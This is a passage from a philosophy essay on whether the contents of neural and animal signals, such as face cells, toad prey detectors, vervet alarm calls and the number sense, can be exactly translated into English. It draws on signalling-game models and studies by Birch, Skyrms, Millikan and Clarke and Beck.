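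Heemskerk illustrates Egan's position with activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain. A researcher could say that the activity represents a face, or that it represents two dots above a curved line, since experimenters sometimes use a drawing like that in place of a face. The activity correlates with both. On Egan's view, as Heemskerk describes it, the researcher says "face" only because readers want to know how people recognise faces.

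Egan sets two conditions for content to be part of a scientific explanation. First, scientists must use the content to distinguish kinds of brain state, so that a change of content would change the system. Second, a natural relation, not the scientists' convenience, must determine the content. Heemskerk accepts both conditions and argues that a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets them.

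Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on photographs of 200 faces and calculated which combinations of landmarks varied most. One combination involved the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They kept 25 such measures of "shape" and another 25 of "appearance", which includes skin texture and colour, so 50 numbers described each face. They found that cells in some patches of the brain responded mainly to shape, and cells in another patch mainly to appearance.

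Both types of cell carry out the same calculation, called a dot product. Each cell has its own 50 numbers, which show how strongly it responds to each measure. To predict the cell's response, we multiply each number for the face by the matching number for the cell and add up the results. If there were just one measure of each kind, a face might score 2 for shape and 3 for appearance. A cell with the numbers 1 and 0 would respond with 2, and a cell with 0 and 1 would respond with 3. Heemskerk argues that since the calculation is the same, the content of the two types distinguishes them.

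Egan could answer that the cells have different numbers, so they do differ mathematically after all. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle explains why a cell has the numbers it has. They come from its responses to features of real faces, and without those features we could learn nothing about face recognition from the numbers. That is a good reply to someone who thinks mathematics is enough, but Egan's explanations already include reliable connections between brain states and the outside world, and a cell's responses to the shape of a face seem to be one such connection.

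Heemskerk thinks such connections are too plentiful to be contents. Faces usually come with hands, but hands play no part in recognising faces. He narrows the connections down by asking what the cell can detect and what the rest of the brain can use. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons that receive its signals treat any rate above 50 as 50. The rest of the brain can't use these signals to tell the two colours apart, even though a scientist with an electrode could, so the difference between green and blue is not part of what the neuron represents to the brain.

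This limit is natural and doesn't depend on what a researcher finds interesting. But Chang and Tsao mainly showed what they could work out from the cells, and Heemskerk agrees that their hypothesis about what the brain can work out needs more testing. Even if the hypothesis is right, Egan could add the limit to her list of facts about the brain and still decline to call the result content. If we know the limit on what later cells can use, we know which features make a difference to them, but we don't obviously know when a cell's signal is wrong.

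Heemskerk's most useful point about exact translation is his concession to Egan that "face" is only a gloss for these cells. He agrees because Chang and Tsao never define "face" and nothing shows that the cells encode faces as such. The ordinary word "shape" is no better, since it also covers triangles and teapots. He thinks "shape" does give the content in the technical sense that Chang and Tsao defined with their landmarks and measures. This English expression is stipulated, but a person can learn what it means by measuring faces, without knowing anything about the cells, which isn't true of "zop".

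The technical term also fits Davidson's comparison better than "fly" and "food" do. Chang and Tsao could have rotated their 50 axes and described the same faces with different combinations of the same measures. The two descriptions would be like two scales for one temperature, because every number for the faces and the cells might change, but all the dot products, and therefore all the predicted responses, would stay the same.

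An accurate description of the features a cell responds to may still not capture how those features matter to a monkey, which has never heard of landmarks or axes. Heemskerk doesn't claim that any everyday word would do better, and speculates that perhaps only our ordinary concept of a face has exactly the content of our word "face."

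## How signals and languages do different work

Heemskerk limits what a neuron represents to what the rest of the brain can use. On this view, a neural signal is part of an arrangement in which one mechanism sends the signal and another acts on it. The philosopher David Lewis introduced a mathematical model of such arrangements in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signs could get their meanings by convention. The model is small enough to describe completely, so any remaining difficulty in saying what its signals mean can't be due to missing facts.

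### Lanterns in a church tower

One of Lewis's examples was Paul Revere's lantern code from the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston could see whether the British army was coming by land or by sea. He was to hang one lantern in the tower for land and two for sea, so that Revere could prepare the right defences. Planer and Godfrey-Smith set out the general model in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. A sender sees the state of the world and follows a rule about which signal to send. A receiver sees only the signal and follows a rule about how to act. How well they do depends on whether the act suits the state.

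The smallest useful version has two states, two signals and two acts. Sender and receiver each get one point if the receiver does act 1 in state 1 or act 2 in state 2, and nothing otherwise. The sender has four possible rules, two that give each state its own signal and two that send the same signal in both states. The receiver also has four, two that give each signal its own act and two that ignore the signal. If the states are equally likely, two of the sixteen combinations always succeed, two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time. The two perfect codes differ only in which signal goes with which state. Each is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can do better by changing its own rule alone. But it is also an equilibrium if the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always prepares for an attack by land, even though the lantern then carries no information.

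Lewis assumed that the sender and receiver were rational and knew a good deal about each other. In 1996 Brian Skyrms showed that natural selection could establish a signaling code without those assumptions, and he later extended the idea to learning. Suppose the sender and receiver start by behaving at random, and each success makes them slightly more likely to repeat what they just did. Once one signal occurs a little more often in state 1, the receiver gains by answering it with act 1, which in turn rewards the sender for using it there. Selection works similarly over generations, because animals with more successful rules leave more offspring. Neither process requires anyone to understand the code, so the model can also apply to parts of a brain.

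Suppose a toad's brain has settled on a perfect code of this kind. A cell fires when there is a worm in a certain place, and the toad turns towards that place when the cell fires. We could read the firing as "There is a worm there" or as "Turn there", and the statement is true exactly when the command is good advice. The model consists only of the two rules, the payoffs and the history that produced the rules, and these are the same under either reading. The earlier dispute between "fly" and "frog food" was about which property a signal reports, but here it isn't clear that the signal is a report at all.

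### Stating and directing at once

Millikan accepts both readings. She calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, because they both describe a situation and direct behaviour. Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* quotes her example of the vervet monkey's snake call. She says other monkeys learn from the call when and where there is a snake and when to take to the trees. But in the playback experiments Withrington describes, vervets that heard a snake call looked down and searched the vegetation, often standing on their hind legs. They ran into the trees when they heard a leopard call. Millikan can correct her translation to "There's a snake, look down" and still hold that the call both describes a situation and directs behaviour.

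In *Primitive Content, Translation, and the Emergence of Meaning in Animal Communication*, Harms (2004) uses signalling games to develop Millikan's theory. A signal has what he calls primitive content if it both tracks something in the surroundings and motivates a response. Harms argues that primitive content has no exact translation into a human language. An English speaker has to choose between the statement "There's a snake" and the command "Look down", whereas a monkey's alarm call is not purely either.

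An English speaker could translate a vervet's call with two sentences, one reporting a snake and one telling listeners to look down. But a listener can believe the first and refuse to obey the second, and a speaker can take back the second while standing by the first ("There's a snake, but don't bother looking"), whereas nobody can take back half of the call. Whether this matters depends on what sameness of content requires. If two representations need only the same satisfaction conditions, the pair of sentences matches the call quite well, since both succeed when there is a snake and the listeners look down. If they also need the same internal structure, the pair fails, because it has two parts and the call has one.

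A single shout of "Snake!" might be a better translation. *Animal metasemantics* (Gasparri 2025) considers treating predator calls as similar to someone exclaiming "predator!" on seeing one. On this treatment, the call contains no hidden sentence. It is appropriate in some circumstances and not in others, but it is never true or false. People who hear "Snake!" in long grass usually look and step back without separating the report from the warning, so this is probably as close as English comes to primitive content. "Snake" is still an English noun, though, which a child can say while pointing at a picture and which also occurs in "There are no snakes in Ireland". Harms is therefore right if a translation has to play the same role as the signal, but his conclusion is harder to defend if a translation only has to be right and wrong on the same occasions.

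### When the two readings come apart

According to Planer and Godfrey-Smith, Lewis distinguished statements from commands by comparing the discretion of the sender and the receiver, meaning their freedom to decide what to do based on whatever else they know. A signal is a statement if the receiver has much more discretion than the sender, and a command if the sender has much more. Later models have refined this proposal, mostly keeping its basic approach.

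Suppose Revere can check a certain bridge and the sexton can't. When Revere sees one lantern, he defends either the road or the river crossing, depending on whether the bridge is passable. One lantern then corresponds to a single state but more than one act, so "The British are coming by land" is a better reading than any simple command. Now suppose the sexton knows about both the bridge and the army, and hangs one lantern whenever it would be best to defend the road. Revere defends the road whenever he sees it. One lantern now corresponds to several states but only one act, so "Defend the road" is the better reading.

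Discretion doesn't fully rule out the other reading. In the first case, the lantern could mean "Defend the road if the bridge is passable and the crossing if it isn't". In the second, it could mean "This is one of the situations in which it is best to defend the road". Both readings fit everything the sexton and Revere do. The simpler readings are preferable because they would still be correct after certain changes. If Revere discovered a better defence against an attack by land, we would have to rewrite the complicated command, but "The British are coming by land" would still be right.

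In Ewert's toads, T5.2 cells fire only weakly after the toad has eaten its fill, so a strong burst depends on more than whether a worm is present, and a turn usually follows it. By Lewis's test, the burst looks more like "Turn towards that" than "There is a worm there". This evidence is only suggestive, because other types of cell help to select the movement and may respond to the same burst in different ways. Place cell activity seems closer to a statement, because a rat that knows where it is can run towards food, turn back or stay put. Filimon's rendering, "I'm by the door", is therefore easier to defend than any command would be.

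### Content as a list of numbers

Skyrms had a different account of what a signal conveys. He asked how the signal changes the probability of every state. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, explains that the result is a vector, or ordered list, with one entry for each state:

entry for state S = log₂ [P(S given the signal) / P(S)]

An entry is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. For Skyrms, the probabilities are the actual frequencies of the states and signals, not anyone's beliefs about them.

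Suppose two states are equally likely, and the signal raises the probability of state 1 to 0.9. The signal's first entry is log₂(0.9/0.5), which is about 0.85, and the second is log₂(0.1/0.5), which is about −2.32. In one of Birch's examples, the states are a nearby eagle, a leopard, a snake and no predator, and the signal's entries are 1.0, 0.26, −1.32 and −1.32. If all four states were equally likely before the signal, their probabilities after it are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1.

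It is hard to find an English sentence with this sort of content. In the case with two states, "State 1 obtains" leaves out the remaining 10 per cent. "State 1 is 90 per cent likely" leaves out where the probabilities started. If state 1 had already been 90 per cent likely before the signal, that sentence would still be true, but both entries would be zero. We could say, "State 1 has gone from 50 per cent likely to 90 per cent, and state 2 from 50 per cent to 10 per cent," and anyone could calculate both entries from that. But the truth of this sentence depends on frequencies over many occasions, so it is still true on the one occasion in ten when the signal occurs in state 2. The sentence is about statistics, and a toad doesn't need to know how common worms are to catch them. In Dennett's terms, the sentence describes what the signal conveys but doesn't express it.

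An English sentence that has the same vector as the signal when someone says it is easy to find. If a friend lives where it rains half the time, and she is right nine times out of ten when she says "It's raining", her remark raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.9. Its entries are then 0.85 and −2.32, the same as the signal's. But a reliable forecaster who says "There's a 90 per cent chance of rain" can change the probabilities by the same amount, and the two sentences don't mean the same thing. If the friend loses her glasses and is right only six times out of ten, the entries for "It's raining" shrink to 0.26 and −0.32, but she still means that it's raining. The vector measures how much we can learn about the weather from what someone says, so it varies with the speaker's reliability while the meaning of the sentence stays the same. Two signals can therefore have identical vectors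 without having the same meaning in the way that two sentences can.

### Getting back to true and false

Skyrms thought that his vectors also contained ordinary propositions. If a signal never occurs in a state, it reduces that state's probability to zero, and that state's entry is minus infinity. Skyrms took the signal to mean that one of the remaining states obtains. If the entries for eagle, leopard, snake and no predator were 1.26, 0.68, −∞ and −∞, the signal would mean "There is an eagle or a leopard". The signal with a probability of 0.9 rules out neither state, so on this account it means only "State 1 or state 2 obtains", which is always true.

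As Birch points out, no signal could be false on this account. A false signal would have to occur in a state that it rules out, but it rules out only those states in which it never occurs. We could allow for false signals by saying that a signal rules out any state whose probability it reduces to 1 per cent or less, but Birch follows Dretske in thinking that the drawbacks are too serious. If a signal makes each of two claims 99 per cent certain, the probability that both are true may be only 98 per cent, so the signal could mean each of them without meaning both. A message could also lose its content as it passed through a series of signals.

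Birch's proposed solution is that a signal means whatever it would indicate at the separating equilibrium nearest to the one senders and receivers are actually in. At a separating equilibrium, each state has its own signal, which the sender sends in that state and no other.

He illustrates this with the Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith named after an Elizabethan poet who, according to legend, lay dying when he gave his water to another wounded soldier. A sender, either needy or healthy, can signal to a related animal, the donor, which can give it water. Suppose, with invented numbers, that water is worth 1 to a needy sender and 0.6 to a healthy one, that the donor loses 0.4 by giving it, and that the sender loses 0.1 by signalling. The two animals are closely enough related for each to count half of the other's gains and losses as its own. A healthy sender that gets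 water by signalling gains 0.6, but loses 0.1 from the signal and another 0.2 from its half of the donor's loss. This leaves it 0.3 better off, so healthy senders have a reason to signal too.

If a quarter of senders are needy, the animals can reach an equilibrium in which every needy sender and a third of the healthy ones signal, and donors give water in response to a quarter of signals. Half of all signals then come from healthy senders. On Skyrms's account the signal means only "I am needy or healthy", so these healthy senders are not lying, though it is natural to say they are. Birch asks what small change would make the signals honest. If signalling reduced a sender's payoff by 0.4 instead of 0.1, a healthy sender would gain nothing by signalling, but a needy one would still gain 0.4. Only needy senders would have to signal, and the signal would rule out being healthy. Birch concludes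 that the signal already means "I am needy" and is false when a healthy sender uses it. The opposite code, in which only healthy senders signal and donors help those that stay silent, would require much less plausible numbers.

This improves on Skyrms's account, since it allows a signal to be false even if it often occurs in the wrong state. But it doesn't determine whether the signal is a statement. At the honest equilibrium, donors give water if and only if they receive the signal, so "Give me water" fits as well as "I am needy". Birch's method produces a statement because it considers the states in which senders signal and ignores what receivers do.

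The method also requires someone to decide what counts as a single state. Vervets sometimes give the leopard call when they see a cheetah. If leopards and cheetahs are separate states, the call is not at a separating equilibrium and may be false when the animal is a cheetah. If both belong to one state, "large cat", the call can be true in either case. Palazzolo (2026), in *What is Animal Communication?*, reports that putty-nosed monkeys similarly give their eagle call in response to falling trees and breaking branches. She points out that the call might mean something like "Terror from above" rather than being an unreliable sign of eagles.

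Birch admits that he has no solution to this problem, which is serious for the toad. If we divide the toad's world into places with and without something wormy, the nearest separating equilibrium makes the signal mean "something wormy". If we divide it into places with and without food, the signal means "food". This is the old disagreement between Neander and Millikan in a new form. Birch suggests we might count two states as one if they always have the same payoffs. This would favour "food" over "wormy", but a fat worm has a different payoff from a thin one, and hardly any real animals have a separate signal for every such difference.

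Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao also think that calling a signal false requires something richer than information. They define a signal's "functional content" by how much each state of the world helps to keep sender and receiver using the signal as they do. Worms and cardboard may both make the toad's cell fire, but only worms help to explain why toads still turn when it does. Functional content therefore gives us a reason to call the response to cardboard a mistake. But it is a matter of degree, so translating it into a single English sentence still leaves something out.

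### What a public language has to do

"There are worms under that log" is useful to an angler, a gardener and a child who hates worms, and the speaker doesn't need to know which of them is listening. In Lewis's terms, the receivers have wide discretion over how to respond, so we can say what the sentence means without mentioning any particular response. A signal inside a toad, however, reaches only other parts of the same toad, and many such signals have one or two regular effects.

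The parts of a body also have more interests in common than speakers do. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a computer search of hundreds of thousands of signalling games with three states. The more the two sides agreed about which acts were best, the more likely it was that informative signals could last, though a few games had such signals even when the two sides disagreed about every pair of acts. People use one language to cooperate, bargain and deceive, so a listener often has to understand a sentence before deciding whether to believe it. It is unclear what it would mean for a toad's strike mechanism to understand a signal without believing it.

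English also differs from these signals in how it expresses negation. In the game with two states, signal 2 fits "State 2 obtains" and "State 1 does not obtain" equally well. If a third state is added with its own signal, none of the three signals means "State 1 does not obtain", which is true in both state 2 and state 3. The sender could adopt a fourth signal with that meaning, but it would need another for "State 2 does not obtain", and so on. An English speaker can put "not" into almost any sentence, including one nobody has used before.

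Speakers can also reuse the parts of a sentence in other sentences. Stegmann (2018), in *The Content of Animal Signals*, quotes a biologist's English version of a male firefly's flash, which mentions the time and place, the male's species, his maturity and his readiness to mate. Each of those words could appear in a sentence about something else, but no part of the flash stands for maturity. Time and place are a special case. Millikan argues that even a simple alarm call has some structure, because when and where the call is made indicate when and where the danger is. Planer and Godfrey-Smith agree, but note that a receiver gets this information automatically if it treats the call as a sign of danger. It would need a real method of interpretation if a call could mean "danger this time next week".

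People can easily use English to talk about things that are absent. Gasparri imagines Martians who try to work out what "pangolin" means by recording what is nearby when people say it. The Martians would struggle because pangolins are rare. A neuroscientist who records what is in front of an animal when a cell fires uses the same method, which works best for signals about the present scene.

Some neural signals are more complex than a firefly's flash. Planer and Godfrey-Smith argue that structured signals may be more common inside animals than between them, because brains combine signals to work out new information as well as passing them on. They imagine an animal that stores how recently it hid each item of food as the strength of a connection between two neurons, with stronger connections for more recent items. The animal can tell which of two items it hid later by comparing the two strengths.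 If strengths were matched to times at random, it would have to learn the answer for every pair. In such a system, the relation between two strengths represents the relation between two times, but no part of the system works like "not" or "next week".

### From different work to different content

A simple function doesn't by itself prevent a signal from having the same content as a sentence. Revere's lantern signal had no parts, no negation and only one use, but the people who set up the code could have agreed in English that one lantern was to mean "The British are coming by land". If they did, the lantern had the same content as that sentence. So even if a signal's content depends on its function, and neural signals have different functions from sentences, it doesn't follow that their contents differ. However, the example doesn't show that a neural signal can have the content of a sentence,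 because the people who set up the code already had a language in which to agree on what the lantern meant.

An example from Gasparri shows that two things can do the same job but have different contents. Josh is nine and fluent in English, but he repeats "School is boring" whenever he is hungry, and at no other time. His parents have noticed this, so they make him food when he says it. In his house, "School is boring" does exactly what "I'm hungry" would do, but it still means that school is boring.

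Josh's sentence can keep its meaning even if its function changes, because it belongs to English, which millions of other people use. A toad's signal has no shared language to fix its meaning, so a difference in function is better evidence of a difference in content for the toad than for Josh. But only some differences in function matter to content. "There is a worm there" is true under the same conditions however many people hear it, and even though people can also use it to lie. Being able to recombine its words affects the sentence's structure, and perhaps how it presents the worm, but not its satisfaction condition. The differences between signals and languages are therefore a strong argument against complete sameness of content, but a much weaker one against sameness of satisfaction conditions.

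Gasparri uses Josh to test whether biologists should borrow terms such as "reference" from the study of language. He sets three conditions, which we can also apply to a neuroscientist who says that a cell's firing "means" that there is a worm. The first, epistemic fertility, is that the borrowed term must explain or describe something that a neutral term wouldn't, without encouraging bad hypotheses. Some researchers have described the "-oo" that Campbell's monkeys add to their alarm calls as a suffix. Gasparri doubts that we learn more from "suffix" than from "a sound at the end of the call with a regular effect", and the word may lead people to expect the monkeys to have grammar. "Means that there is a worm" does a little better, since it explains why turning is useful to the toad. But it may also lead researchers to look for a general concept of a worm in the toad, which nothing in Ewert's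 experiments requires.

Intensional depth requires clear, binding rules for when a term applies. A neuroscientist who says that firing "means" a worm only because the two usually occur together is using "means" as we do in "Smoke means fire". That use is legitimate, but it gives her no reason to call the firing false when a cardboard worm triggers it.

The remaining condition, grammatical congruity, is the hardest to meet. It requires that the new definition of the term not give wrong results when applied to human language. Skyrms's vector fails as a definition of meaning, because it would change the meaning of "It's raining" whenever the speaker lost her glasses. Birch's proposal has trouble with Josh, whose household is already at a separating equilibrium with two states, hungry and not hungry. On Birch's account, "School is boring" would mean that Josh is hungry. Birch could reply that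 the sentence belongs to a much larger system than one household, and that his account is mainly about simple signals. But if "content" has one definition for signals in toads and another for sentences, it is no longer clear what it means to say that a signal and a sentence have the same content or different content.

All of this assumes that we know which part of a brain is the receiver. Planer and Godfrey-Smith warn that not everything that comes after a signal is part of its receiver. In the clearest cases, the sender and receiver are separate animals, and the signal between them is something passive, like a sound. Hormones are fairly similar. Neurons are more difficult because they create new patterns of activity as well as passing activity along, so it is often unclear where a message ends and its user begins. Rosa Cao has argued in separate work that the receiver of a meaningful signal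 must have some flexibility in how it responds, and must be able to use its responses to get something it needs from its surroundings. A single neuron meets neither condition well, so she thinks that signals about the outside world need something like the whole animal as their receiver. The whole toad can turn towards a worm and benefit from eating it, but it acts on the activity of many cells at once. "There is a worm there" might then be a good translation of that combined activity, but not of what any one cell contributes to it.

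## What a sense of number represents

Words like "worm" and "food" are vague, but "eight" applies only to collections of exactly eight things. So if an animal has an internal state that means eight, English ought to have the right word for it. Many animals, including people, can judge roughly how many things they see or hear without counting them. Psychologists call this ability the number sense, or the approximate number system.

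### Separating number from size

Twenty nuts cover more ground than ten, so an animal that chooses the twenty may only be comparing areas. Surface area, density and the space a group takes up all tend to vary with number. *Number Without Language*, a collection of animal studies, describes it as unclear whether every species represents number or some rely on these other quantities.

Experimenters therefore try to make size useless as a clue. In 1998 Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace taught two rhesus monkeys to touch pictures of one, two, three and four items in that order, while varying the size, shape and colour of the items. They then gave the monkeys pairs of pictures with between five and nine items, without rewarding any answer. Both monkeys tended to touch the smaller number first, although they had never learned an order for these numbers.

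Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, describes a study of six-month-old babies by Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke (2000). They showed each baby pictures with the same number of dots until the baby lost interest, then changed the number and measured how long the baby looked. Babies used to 8 dots looked longer at 16, but not reliably longer at 12. Xu and Spelke controlled for brightness, density and dot size, so the babies were probably reacting to number. The looking times show only that the babies noticed a change, not that they took 16 to be more than 8. Looking time is also a noisy measure, but in 2010 Melissa Libertus and Brannon found the same pattern with a different method, and babies who did well in one session tended to do well in the next.

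Hilary Barth and her colleagues (2005) showed five-year-olds some blue dots, covered them up, showed them some red dots, and asked whether there were more blue or more red. The children did better than chance, even though they couldn't yet count properly and some displays had as many as 58 dots. They were most accurate when the ratio of blue to red was 4:7, less accurate at 4:6, and least accurate at 4:5. They did just as well when they compared the blue dots with a series of tones, which have no surface area or density on a screen.

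In another version of the experiment, two groups of blue dots moved behind a block one after the other, and the children had to compare the total with a group of red dots. They again did better than chance. A child who had stored only "more" or "fewer" couldn't have worked out the total, so the children must have stored something fairly definite about the size of each group.

### Weber's law

The children's scores follow Weber's law, the principle that how easily we can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. This could happen if each look at *n* dots produced an estimate, and repeated estimates formed a bell-shaped curve around *n* with a standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of 0.15*n*. About two-thirds of the estimates of 8 dots would then fall within 1.2 of 8, and about two-thirds of the estimates of 10 dots within 1.5 of 10.

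An observer who wants the larger group picks the one with the larger estimate. If the groups have *a* and *b* dots, and *b* is larger, the chance of picking correctly is

P(correct) = Φ[(b − a) / (0.15 × √(a² + b²))]

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For 8 and 10, the top of the fraction is 2 and the bottom is about 1.92. The result is Φ(1.04), so the observer is right about 85 per cent of the time. For 16 and 20, the top and bottom both double, and the observer is right equally often. For 16 and 18, the top is 2 again but the bottom is about 3.61, and the observer is right only about 71 per cent of the time.

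### Number or numerosity

In *The number sense represents (rational) numbers*, Clarke and Beck (2021) defend the usual view that the number sense represents numbers. One of their reasons is that its response, like number itself, depends on what counts as one thing. A group entering a restaurant has only one weight, but it can be one party, four couples or eight people. People see fewer items when thin lines join pairs of dots, even if they know about the illusion and try to ignore the lines. Unattached lines, or joining lines with small gaps, don't have this effect. The amount of ink is nearly the same in each case, so the number sense seems to respond to separate objects.

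An English translation needs a suitable noun as well as a number word. Clarke and Beck acknowledge in *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions* that people don't treat ten joined pairs of dots as equal in number to ten single dots. So neither "ten objects" nor "twenty dots" fits what people see when they look at the pairs, and it isn't obvious which noun would.

Many psychologists prefer to say that animals represent "numerosity" rather than "number". Clarke and Beck object that nobody seems to know what a numerosity is. Barth and Shusterman, in *Numerical cognition needs more and better distinctions, not fewer*, answer that they use the word for a property of what an animal sees or hears, namely how many items there are. They find "number" ambiguous, because it can also mean a numeral or a mathematical object. Clarke and Beck reply that "square" is ambiguous in much the same way, since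 it can refer to a mathematical object or to the shape of a kitchen tile, but nobody has proposed a separate word such as "squareosity" for the tile's shape.

So far this is mostly a disagreement about words. In Barth and Shusterman's sense, a group with a numerosity of eight is just a group of eight, so replacing "number" with "numerosity" wouldn't change the satisfaction conditions of any translation. Their more serious worry is that calling everything "number" hides what the number sense lacks. It doesn't represent exactness or the step from each whole number to the next, both of which are essential to the ordinary idea of a whole number. Clarke and Beck accept these differences but treat them as differences in mode of presentation. On their view, "eight" can name the right property even though a monkey doesn't think of that property as English speakers do. A Fregean would then say that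 "eight" doesn't translate the monkey's state exactly. But "numerosity" wouldn't translate it exactly either, since it also doesn't capture how the monkey thinks of the property.

Clarke and Beck regard Tyler Burge's theory as the strongest rival to their own. Burge thinks the number sense represents "pure magnitudes", which the ancient Greeks introduced to compare quantities of any kind by their ratios. Steven Gross, writing with Burge and another colleague, argues that this suits a system that can't count or match items one to one. Clarke and Beck reply that pure magnitudes are too fine-grained, because the Greeks also used them for ratios we now express with irrational numbers such as √2, and no experiment shows that the number sense responds to these. If Burge's supporters restrict the theory to magnitudes of collections of separate things, Clarke and Beck think those magnitudes are just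 whole numbers under another name.

José Luis Bermúdez suggests that the system represents only comparisons, such as there being as many apples as oranges. We can establish that by pairing each apple with an orange, without using numbers. But the children in Barth's experiment had to compare red dots with dots they could no longer see. Memory for individual objects gets much worse beyond three or four, so they can't have remembered as many as 58 hidden dots individually and paired them off. They must have remembered a summary of how many there were.

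Someone could still coin a word for exactly what the number sense represents. Clarke and Beck warn that a researcher can always make a content fit better by inventing a concept that allows for all the noise in a system. They recommend starting with properties that science already recognises and giving these up only for a good reason. There is a good reason, for example, when children systematically confuse heat with temperature, because neither word describes what they have in mind. This is sensible advice for choosing between scientific hypotheses, but a newly coined word may still describe an unusual state more accurately than a familiar one, even if the familiar word is more useful to science.

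### "Eight" and "about eight"

Suppose a monkey looks at 8 dots and its estimate is 8.3. We might round this to the nearest whole number and read it as "eight", or read it more loosely. The table shows how often such estimates would be right by three standards, using the same scatter as before.

| Dots shown | Exactly right | Within one | Within a quarter of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32% | 79% | 96% |
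| 16 | 17% | 47% | 94% |
| 80 | 3% | 10% | 91% |

The monkey's state is usually wrong if it means an exact number, and almost always wrong for large groups, but it is usually right if it means "about eight", as long as "about" allows a wider margin for larger numbers. The English word does this to some extent, but English speakers mostly use it with round numbers. They say "about 80" and seldom "about 83", whereas an estimate need not be a round number.

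An imprecise number sense could have precise contents that are sometimes false, such as "eight", or imprecise contents, such as "about eight". A digital scale that shows 503 grams for a bag of flour and then 511 grams for the same bag gives precise readings, at least one of which is false. If a scale is marked only "light", "medium" and "heavy", its readings are imprecise but may all be true. Clarke says we can't tell from the experiments which kind of scale the number sense resembles. When a child sees six dots, her state might mean exactly six, or exactly five by mistake, or "6ish", or "between five and seven". Clarke prefers a range with probabilities attached, although an English sentence that listed these would have the same problem as one that spelled out Skyrms's vector. All these contents fit the results if there is enough noise in how the brain extracts the number. In the example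 with 8 and 10 dots, the observer is right 85 per cent of the time whichever content we give the estimates, because the calculation uses only their sizes.

Lyons (2021), in *Contents of the approximate number system*, argues that the system's contents are genuinely approximate. Clarke and Beck allow that the contents may be ranges, but deny that a range could account for all the imprecision. They argue that if seeing ten dots always produced the content "8 to 12", people should be able to pick the middle of the range and reliably answer "ten", which they can't.

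A supporter of Lyons might answer that the errors arise when observers turn a range into a number word. However, Clarke and Beck could make the same point without using words. If 8 dots always produced a range centred on 8, and 10 dots one centred on 10, an observer who compared the centres would never confuse the two groups. Since observers do confuse them, the range must vary from one look to the next. So the noise can't all be in the content, though this doesn't show that the content is an exact number.

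Brian Ball, in another commentary on Clarke and Beck's article, gives a reason to distinguish "eight" from "roughly eight". If there are nine items, "roughly eight" is correct and "eight" isn't, so the two differ in what they represent, not only in how. Ball expects Clarke and Beck to say that states of the number sense are more or less accurate, rather than simply true or false, and that there may be no fact about which property they represent. That would make the number sense rather like the frog's prey signal as Bergman describes it, but it would also be a reason to deny that either English phrase is an exact translation.

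The philosopher Christopher Peacocke suggests the phrase "that many", as in "that many dots", which has the advantage of containing no number word. Clarke and Beck report that he thinks the number sense is like this phrase in three ways. Neither picks out one specific number, uses a standard system such as numerals, or lets a person reliably recognise the same number on another occasion. They add that "that many" is probably specific when we say it, because we can count, but wouldn't be in a community where nobody could count or match items one to one.

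This makes "that many" a better translation when used by someone who can't count. A person who points at some dots and says "There are that many dots" is right however many there are, but the number sense does make mistakes, for instance when lines join the dots. The phrase works better for comparing two groups than for describing one, because "There are that many here too", said while pointing first at one group and then at another, can be false.

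### Ratios and fractions

Clarke and Beck also claim that the number sense represents rational numbers such as 3.5, though not irrational ones such as √2. They cite experiments in which people, including young children, use the number sense to choose the better of two gambles by comparing ratios. Lyons thinks such evidence supports only the claim that it represents whole numbers and ratios between them. Peacocke agrees that someone can appreciate that 6:4, 12:8 and 3:2 are all the same ratio without treating it as a single number, one and a half. In English, this is roughly the difference between "three for every two" and "one and a half times as many".

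Ball suggests a way to find out whether the number sense represents rational numbers or just ratios. We can add a half and a quarter to get three-quarters, but we can't add the ratios 1:2 and 1:4. If the number sense can add such quantities, it represents rational numbers. Clarke and Beck welcomed the suggestion but knew of no experiment that had tried it.

Qu, Clarke, Luzzi and Brannon (2024), in *Rational number representation by the approximate number system*, tested a related prediction using the illusion with joined dots. People's comparisons of ratios depended on how many items they seemed to see, and not just on other visual properties. The comparisons didn't depend on verbal working memory or explicit counting. People also seemed to compare a part with the whole, as in a fraction, rather than one part with another. Given three orange dots and two blue ones, for example, they would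 compare the orange dots with all five dots rather than with the two blue ones. This makes "three-fifths" a better description than "three to two", but it doesn't show that people can add three-fifths to anything, so Ball's test remains separate.

### Four reasons why words might fail

All these proposals assume that some English expression could fit if we chose it carefully. Beck (2013), in *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think*, argues that this is unlikely for animal thought in general. The paper begins with two claims that seem to conflict. "Realism" is the claim that animals have mental representations with definite contents, and that these affect their behaviour. "Indeterminacy" is the claim that we can't at present state those contents precisely in words. If you and I watch snow falling outside the window, I can be fairly sure that one of your thoughts is that it's snowing. Beck thinks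 we never have such a clear case with animals, and considers four explanations.

Even with more time, or with animals that could talk, researchers would probably still struggle to establish what animals think. Beck discusses an example, the chimpanzee Sarah, in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?* (2019). When experimenters showed Sarah a person struggling to reach some bananas, she chose a stick rather than a key, and when they showed her a person stuck in a cage, she chose the key. The experimenters concluded that she had concepts of intention, belief and knowledge. Other researchers objected, and hundreds of studies over the following decades did not settle the matter. Sarah had also learned a rudimentary language, but this only replaced the question of what she was thinking with the question of what her words meant.

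The third explanation is that animals' thoughts have unfamiliar contents. Beck's answer, as Crelier describes it, is that people can learn unfamiliar contents. Someone who spends years on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* comes to understand the Greek word *eudaimonia*, and a physics student learns what an inertial frame is. Crelier doubts that this separates people from animals. Even the scholar can't give a short English equivalent of *eudaimonia* without distorting it, and has to give a long explanation instead. A scientist who has spent years studying one species is in much the same position.

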